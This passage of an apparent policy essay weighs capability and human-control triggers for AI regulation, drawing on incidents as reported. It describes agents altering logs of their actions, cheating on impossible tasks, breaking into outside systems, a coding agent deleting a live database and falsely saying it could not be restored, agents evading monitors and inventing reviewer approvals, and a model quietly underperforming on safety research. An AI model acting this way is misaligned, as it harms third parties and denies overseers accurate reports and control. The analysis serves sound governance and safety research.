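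OpenAI made these estimates itself, after it knew what to look for, and METR did not check them. The logs were also not perfectly reliable, since METR found that agents had made small alterations to the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even if OpenAI's figures are too favourable, a hundredfold difference with the same underlying model is strong evidence that the controls mattered.

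An AND rule, which applies only when a model is both highly capable and loosely supervised, would have covered OpenAI before the breach if it had included tests. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule, which combines a capability threshold with a condition about what the model can do in its environment. It requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

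Neither trigger would have dealt with everything that went wrong. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. METR says the agents usually began looking for ways to cheat after receiving a task that turned out to be impossible. A duty to watch the agents might have caught the cheating, but better tasks, or training that taught the agents to give up, might have prevented much of it.

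### Anthropic's incidents and an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Meta made a similar disclosure.

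In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Claude spent roughly 10 to 34 hours on each run without human input. In the incident whose impact Anthropic considered most serious, Claude took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

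The models in these incidents had an open connection, so they did not need to escape, and they got into the outside systems with basic, well-known techniques. The capability trigger would have applied because Anthropic was testing some of the most capable models of the time. A weaker model with the same connection might have done some of the same damage, but it would still have needed the persistence to work around obstacles for many hours, an ability that tests can measure.

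A human-control trigger based on supervision would have applied from the beginning, but one based on documented permissions might not have. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, did not know that the machines could reach the internet. An inspector would not have learned this from their documents and would have had to test the connection to find the mistake.

The incidents also make it harder to decide who should bear the duty. Anthropic supplied the models, and Irregular built the environment. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that checking the connections beforehand might have prevented the incidents. A law that placed the duty only on "the deployer" could lead to an argument over which company that was.

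It is not obvious whether these incidents were accidents or cases of loss of control. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its assessment, and it now thinks that the models were reckless and biased towards interpreting the evidence in ways that let them continue. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming that it was part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

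This makes it harder to write a separate trigger for each way an agent could cause harm. If a company with full access to the transcripts needed weeks to decide what had gone wrong, a regulator could not expect to know beforehand. It is more practical to place duties on any capable agent that runs unsupervised, whatever kind of failure might follow.

Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, its successor, did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. The results are still some evidence that a newer model can be less reckless, so a capability score alone would be a poor guide to this kind of risk.

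Some of the controls Anthropic tested afterwards would have helped. The cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. But a monitor that reviewed models' written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated. A legal duty to monitor would therefore not be enough if any monitor satisfied it. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

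### Accidents and permissions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to make no further changes without permission. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

This was close to a real version of the hospital example. A capability trigger would have applied only if the model behind the agent was among the most advanced. Even then, the duties would have fallen on that model's developer, which had not decided what the agent could access in Lemkin's project.

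Whether a human-control trigger would have applied depends on what it measured. Lemkin was in regular contact with the agent, so a rule based on whether a user was supervising it might have exempted it. Osmond and Jego recommend inspecting the list of commands that an agent can run without confirmation. A rule based on that list would have covered the agent before the deletion and placed the duty on Replit, which controlled those permissions. Lemkin's instruction could not replace limits on the agent's permissions, because the agent could ignore it. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate live databases from development databases. That separation protects live databases however capable the agent is, because the agent cannot reach them.

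Single incidents show little about how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. An AI judge looked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the checks on its work without permission, and overselling, in which it makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences. In some severe cases, agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it.

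| Source of the sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public collection | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own work | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's headline figure of around 2% for each problem therefore describes only the public collection. Across both collections, each rate is about 1.1%. A company running 10,000 sessions a day could expect about 190 severe cases of monitor evasion at the public rate, and almost none at Transluce's rate. The two collections may have differed in their tasks, models or users, and the study does not establish which explains the gap.

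These results are a problem for both triggers. A human-control trigger might exempt a coding session as supervised because the user sets the task and can check the result. But an agent that disables tests or invents an approval weakens the supervision that justified the exemption. The study also provides no basis for setting a capability threshold. Zhang warns that comparisons between models are unreliable because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. More capable models might disable tests or invent approvals either more often or less often.

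### When each trigger can be assessed

A developer can test a system's capabilities before release, but the degree of human control depends on how people use the system and can change from day to day. Lemkin banned changes midway through a project. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but more than 50 of them were exchanging messages within a few hours of the first message.

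Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on assumptions that fit agents poorly: that a system has clear limits when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility for it belongs to clearly defined parties. An agent's risks can change during a single task as it gains access to new systems, and an assessment made at deployment would not record that change.

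A regulator could not reassess every agent continuously, but a law could require a new assessment after certain events, such as giving an agent a new tool, removing an approval step, or restarting a system after a security incident. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July would have been a natural point for an assessment. The company had just found that someone or something had gained administrator-level access to one of its systems, and it knew that earlier activity had come from its own agents. If OpenAI had been required to explain why the next run would be safe, the people responsible for the response might have received the information from May and June.

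Capability triggers can also apply earlier, through provisional precautions like those Heim and Koessler propose. A developer about to test a new model usually knows how its predecessor performed, so it could secure the test as if the new model were more dangerous and relax the precautions afterwards.

### Tests inside the developer and the EU exemption

Rules that start when a company sells or deploys a system usually do not cover its own tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets this as the period before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. On that interpretation, the Act could cover an agent that a developer's own staff use for their work, but not one that the developer is still testing. Apollo adds that it remains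 uncertain how the Act applies to general-purpose models used internally.

Other parts of the law support a broader interpretation. The Act's preamble, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, exempts models from the duties if a company uses them purely internally, provided that the use isn't essential to serving others and doesn't affect people's rights. But it treats models with systemic risk separately because of the harm they could do. *Navigating the AI Act*, a guide from the accountancy firm BDO, describes the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk as continuing throughout a model's life, beginning with the main training run.

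The conflict is greatest for a model that never reaches the market. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If the exemption lasts until release, the company could keep such a model in testing, and outside the Act, indefinitely.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the outlet that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, an agent does not go into service by escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026),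 which relays the Euronews report, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural, but the official's position better fits the exemption's purpose. Lawmakers exempt research partly because its effects are usually confined to the laboratory. Still, the official's approach would fail the second of the three questions, on timing. If the Act applies only after an agent has escaped, it can support a fine but could not have required OpenAI to take precautions before restarting the tests.

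Another legal argument would place the failure before the escape. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the argument succeeded, developers would have a reason to secure their tests in advance, because a regulator could ask what they had done to prevent an escape.

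Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests to leading developers asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, and Stanciuc notes that fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

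The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by two members of the US Congress in July 2026, has a similar gap. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders, and its sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report serious incidents only if they occurred outside "red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing". The breach began in a structured test, so a developer could argue that it would not have to report a similar one. The bill's draft was dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew about the breach.

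A good reason to treat tests leniently is that developers have to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that companies will choose not to look for dangerous properties also applies here. A law could protect this work by exempting what happens inside a test while still covering its effects on anyone else's systems. It could also require a developer to secure and monitor the environment before giving a highly capable model any tools. Outsiders can examine such work without stopping it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part months before the breach. A legal duty would extend that kind of scrutiny to developers that would not agree to it voluntarily.

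## Whether capability can be measured, and how capability triggers are evaded

To apply a capability trigger, someone must establish how capable a model is. Most laws begin by counting training operations, but Anthropic has given evidence that this count is a poor guide to capability. On 4 December 2026, its co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that these include some models that advanced the frontier of AI ability, and that some used considerably fewer operations than that.

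California and New York both set their compute threshold at 10^26, so a model trained with less creates no duties of its own under either law, however capable it is. McCandlish's figure includes the later stages of training as well as pre-training. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to have used more.

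### How a compute threshold goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and fewer than 10^25 after about 1.3 years (log 10 ÷ log 6).

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. By this arithmetic, an ability that took 10^26 operations then will take fewer than 10^25 by about January 2027, when New York's law takes effect.

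The tenfold fall takes 2.1 years if efficiency only triples each year, and one year if efficiency improves tenfold. The estimate of 1.3 years may also be too short. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so a developer that trained with a tenth of the compute would lose part of the benefit. In Davidson's invented example, one design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Even the slower rate of improvement would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

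A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, as chips get cheaper and more companies can afford large training runs. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They start from total AI compute, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, and assume that 40% of it goes to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divide that share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023.

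| Threshold | Public models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to doubt these numbers. The forecast extrapolates from estimates of training compute, and McCandlish says that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Claude models needed. If the same is true of other developers' models, fewer models will cross each threshold than Kumar and Manning expect. They also warn that their forecast may be too low, because their database lists only notable models and probably misses many smaller ones.

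The same threshold can therefore be over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once. For example, one company might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations using today's methods, and a more skilful company might train another with 6 × 10^25 eighteen months later. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the newer model is equivalent to one trained with about 9 × 10^26 operations using today's methods, three times as many as the first. A threshold of 10^26 covers the weaker model and misses the stronger one. Raising it above 3 × 10^26 would exempt the weaker model but still miss the stronger one, and lowering it below 6 × 10^25 would cover both, along with many models weaker than either.

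Anthropic nevertheless favours lowering the threshold, and since June 2026 has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

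Sacks has a point about numbers, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast has about twice as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26. But a revenue test like those in California and New York would spare most small firms the heaviest duties. The objection that the lower threshold is far below 10^27 is weaker, because Anthropic has advanced the frontier with less than 10^26. A better objection is that the lower threshold would go out of date as quickly as the old one.

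McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. This claim is hard to assess because OpenAI's models carried out the breach, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures.

### What the count leaves out

Lawmakers cannot deal with better methods simply by lowering the threshold on a schedule, because developers have also changed where ability comes from. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned early that laws assumed progress would come from larger pre-training runs, while companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering.

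Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examined the problem in 2025 with writers from Google DeepMind. When officials drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Reasoning training, which mostly uses reinforcement learning, changed that. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. On hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. The extra training probably used less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training, although o1 also spent more time on each answer.

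Other work contributes to a model without appearing in its compute count. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Developers also use models to grade answers during reinforcement learning and to write training data, which accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4. The AI Act counts the compute used to write such data, but President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. Tools can also make a finished model much more useful without further training.

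A law could count more of this compute, but if it adds the teacher model's compute to the student's, a tiny email-sorting model could count as a frontier model because it was trained on one's outputs. Leaving out the teacher's compute could let a student with most of a dangerous model's capabilities fall below the threshold. Nobody yet knows how to weight the different kinds of compute so that the total matches capability, and Epoch AI doubts that updating the threshold alone will be enough.

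Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI would still use compute to choose which models to examine, partly because the most advanced abilities will probably keep appearing among the companies that spend the most. That is a better reason to count a company's total compute than to count the compute of any single run. Kaplan, too, thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. But he expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

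### A limit on pretraining loss

If compute is too far removed from ability, a regulator could measure what the compute achieved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). His measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before any later training.

A model reads text it has not seen before and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. With natural logarithms, it equals e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.904 then means a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two or three equally likely tokens.

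OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own source code. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Pachocki suggests that developers should agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

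Loss has advantages as a trigger. It summarises many abilities in one number, and it does not hit its limit as quickly as ordinary tests do. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns to act. In some experiments, models did no better than guessing at certain tasks until their loss fell below a particular level, so a low loss might warn of an ability nobody has tested for. But the warning is vague. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

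Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pre-training. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
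| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

Anthropic calculated these scores itself, and *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that Anthropic's version of the index includes internal tests, so the scores are not comparable with the public ones. This matters little here because the argument needs only the differences among OpenAI's models, and o1 also scored much higher than GPT-4o on public science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning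 models.

Judging by the table, loss still seems informative for comparing models that go through similar later training, but misleading when their later training differs. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked the reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, and the one of these two with the lower loss scored 10 points higher.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores. A fixed limit based on loss could therefore have become much stricter in 2026 relative to what the models could do. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the acceleration is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

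Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the text in the sample and on how each company divides text into tokens. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, less than a third of the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, yet the two models' capability scores are 179.4 and 176.4 respectively. A common limit would need a common sample that no developer had trained on and an agreed way of scoring it.

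### Whether developers would game the loss

Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how it adjusts the model near the end of pre-training, add a second training goal, or measure the loss on text in an unfamiliar format. The finished product might be just as good, and customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. Making a finished model look weaker on a broad set of tests has a bigger downside, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

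That argument works for general ability but not for dangerous abilities, because commercial pressure only discourages a company from understating the abilities it sells. Few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens, so a developer would lose little if its model scored badly on a test of that knowledge.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to chase high scores by any means. Anthropic runs thousands of these training tasks and has linked flawed ones to some recent incidents. In automated audits of four models that went through the same later training, those with stronger pre-training misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this evidence as preliminary, partly because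 Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. But OpenAI found that stronger pre-training also lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, accepts many of these criticisms but supports the limit anyway. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A company could build a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Because −log 0 is infinite, the model's loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but there are probably subtler ones. It may also be unclear what counts as gaming when a company has an honest reason to train for something other than predicting the next token.

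They would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. They also worry about an "overhang", in which improvements to methods build up while developers are barred from using them. A company that broke the limit or stole the methods could then advance very quickly, so they would also prefer a limit on research into better pre-training.

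They argue for going ahead because a flawed limit would still slow development, and developers could amend it as they learned how people got around it. They think reinforcement learning alone might produce an AI researcher better than any human, but that this possibility makes the limit incomplete rather than harmful. Their argument is persuasive if the alternative is no limit, but less so for a legal trigger that decides which models require safety work, because a model that the limit missed, as it would have missed o3, might get no scrutiny. Loss works better as an early warning that a model needs testing, with no exemption for models that don't set it off.

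### Why a test score is only a minimum

Testing a finished model avoids these proxies, but a test can show only what the model did during that test. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They try different instructions, give the model tools, allow it several attempts, and sometimes train it on similar tasks or remove its tendency to refuse. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

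A developer usually wants to show that a model is below a threshold, which takes evidence of failure. If an agent fails a hacking task 20 times in a row, testers still cannot confidently rule out a success rate of up to 14%, because an agent with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would fail that often about one time in 20 (0.86^20 is about 0.05). An attacker who could make 50 attempts with an agent that succeeds 14% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once.

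The amount of computing a model can use during a test also makes a large difference to its results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this by running the same tasks with increasing token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that around 8% of its narrower hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On a longer exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

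A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents generally need more tokens for work that takes people longer. To compare models, AISI estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. For the most capable models it tested, that length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a law set its threshold at eight hours of expert hacking work, the same model would be below the threshold when tested with 2.5 million tokens and well above it with 50 million.

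The computing budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra computing. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in improvement was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A regulator that relied on tests with small computing budgets would therefore predict that models will reach a threshold later than they actually do.

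More computing does not always raise a model's score. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. The gains were largest in work such as programming and hacking, where an agent can check its own results and try again. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that is still informative by checking whether the number of tasks a model can solve has stopped rising. Regulators could then require a developer that wanted to show a model was below a threshold to keep increasing the budget until the score levelled off.

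How far a test should go also depends on how much an attacker would spend. Claude's attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, and a test that stopped after a few dollars' worth of computing would have shown no sign of it. But no developer can spend $100,000 on every task in every test, so AISI is also looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

Even a generous budget doesn't help if the tasks are too easy, because once models solve nearly everything in a test, a high score no longer shows where their ability ends. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how developers and researchers kept building harder tests to show that models remained below dangerous levels, and how by early 2026 models were reaching the top of METR's set of long software tasks too. Companies then have to rely more on judgment. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card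 Part 2 Frontier Alignment* agrees with Anthropic's decision to release that model under its existing safeguards but argues that the process for making such decisions was breaking down.

### Models that suspect a test or hold back

We have assumed so far that the model is doing its best, or at least not trying to fail. But recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and at least one has deliberately done worse work, or something close to it.

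In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will do something harmful when it has the chance. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside the test.

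The 96% figure does not show that the model hid any ability, because the test concerned behaviour rather than skill, and a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. The figure also does not show that the model can tell a test from real work. It may be suspicious everywhere, in which case it would not know when it could safely misbehave. The high rate does make it harder to find out whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour, because testers have only the remaining 4% of cases to compare with those in which it suspected a test.

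OpenAI has more direct evidence about performance. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

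On these tasks, a score could understate the model's capability by more than a third, and the model did not disclose this. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the behaviour. The company associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, but did not find the exact cause.

OpenAI did not find that the model was trying to stay below a capability threshold. This is still a concern because tests for dangerous abilities ask a model to do things it might well have ethical doubts about, such as planning an attack. Testers would easily spot an open refusal and could try to get past it, but a model that quietly performed poorly would look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was.

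OpenAI's method suggests a partial check, in which testers present the same task in several ways and treat the best result as the minimum the model can do. A gap between versions then reveals some hidden ability. But a model that held back equally in every version would show no gap, and GPT-6 Astra may have been capable of more than the 16%.

### How developers could stay below a threshold

Developers also have reasons to keep their measurements low, since crossing a threshold costs money and takes time. Some of the methods below are ordinary industry practice, so it is hard to distinguish evasion from good engineering.

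| Method | How it keeps a model below the threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting or relabelling training | The company counts parts of one training run as separate projects, or calls some of it research | Hypothetical |
| Shifting effort to later stages | The model gains ability through reinforcement learning, which adds little to the compute count and nothing to the loss measure | Documented as a practice, but not as evasion |
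| Distillation | The count includes the small model's training but not the large model's | Documented as a practice, but not as evasion |
| Weak elicitation | Testers use small budgets, few attempts or poor tools | Documented that this lowers scores; deliberate use is hypothetical |
| Rewriting the threshold | The company changes its own policy before or after a model reaches a level | Documented changes to what follows from a threshold; the motive is disputed |

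Splitting would work best where a law is vague about which computing counts toward one model. A company might train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and pass it to a subsidiary, which adds another 5 × 10^25. The total is 1.4 × 10^26, but each company has stayed below 10^26. SB 53 makes splitting harder by including later fine-tuning in the count. Relabelling is harder to stop, since a company could describe the computing used to generate training data as general research useful for several models.

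The shift to later training stages has already happened. Mowshowitz observes from OpenAI's figures that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining loss, so nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later stages. OpenAI had good commercial reasons for this, and no law limited pretraining loss. But its progress shows that a developer could comply with such a limit and still improve its models a great deal.

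Distillation is similar. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly by having them learn from a much larger one, Behemoth. Small models are cheaper and faster to run, so a company would do this even if there were no threshold to avoid. Whatever the motive, a regulator who saw only the compute used to train the small model would underestimate its capability, so the law should require developers to disclose which larger model it learned from.

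Weak elicitation may be the easiest way to evade a capability trigger and the hardest to prove. A company could stop a test at 2.5 million tokens, citing cost, and nobody could show that it had wanted a low score. Outside testers with little access can also fail to elicit a model's full abilities. A 2024 commentary, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that the British institute had received only shallow access to that model, and warned that users with more time might later find abilities the testers had missed.

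A company that wrote its own threshold can avoid it openly by changing the policy. Anthropic's move away from its original commitment to pause is the clearest documented case. The company announced the change and gave its reasons, so calling it evasion in the same sense as a rigged test would be unfair, but the effect on the public can be much the same. A threshold in law avoids this problem because the company can't amend it alone.

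### Making the triggers harder to evade

One response is to adjust compute thresholds over time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a regulator could keep up by dividing the threshold by about 2.4 every six months. That would make compliance harder to plan, and each cut would extend the obligations to more old and harmless models. The European Commission can already raise or lower the AI Act's threshold, while a threshold in an American state law stays the same until legislators amend it or give an agency the power to do so.

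Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that rises automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, a number a regulator could plan for. This would keep the threshold from covering ever more models, but it would still miss capable ones. If the largest runs use 10^27 operations, as Sacks suggests, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

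Outside evaluators can counter more of the methods in the table if they see more than the finished model. An evaluator with access to training records could find a hidden teacher or a split training run, and one with a large enough budget could repeat a test that the developer ended early. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving evaluators access like that of their own staff. That access needs to include unreleased models. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, almost seven points above Claude Fable 5.2, so evaluators who tested only public models would have missed it.

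Even good evaluators will often be unable to confirm that a model is below a threshold. The safest rule is then to apply the safeguards until the developer can show that they are unnecessary, as several companies did in 2025. This removes most of the incentive for weak elicitation, because developers can no longer gain an exemption by testing poorly. It also applies unnecessary safeguards to more models, especially as models become too capable for existing tests to show that they are below the threshold. The rule is therefore easier to defend for measures that impose little burden, such as monitoring for misuse, than for a long delay in release.

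Kaplan proposes using several measures together, so that a developer could not avoid scrutiny by lowering just one. Pretraining loss would give early warning. Developers would then test the finished model's general ability and its ability to escape monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up their research. Kaplan would combine this with Amodei's idea that a company should wait a number of days after finishing a new internal model before using it for AI research, so that evaluators could test the model before it helped build its successor.

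## Whether human approval amounts to control

Human-control triggers are also difficult to apply because control is hard to measure. The easiest sign to check is whether a person approves a system's actions. A rule that exempts systems with an approver assumes that the approver makes them safer, but the approver's control may be only nominal, meaning that the role exists on paper whether or not it changes outcomes. Control is effective when the person actually notices and stops harmful actions. Two experiments published in 2026 suggest that approval is often closer to nominal control.

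### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code normally asked for a user's approval before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at systems outside the user's own. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking for approval.

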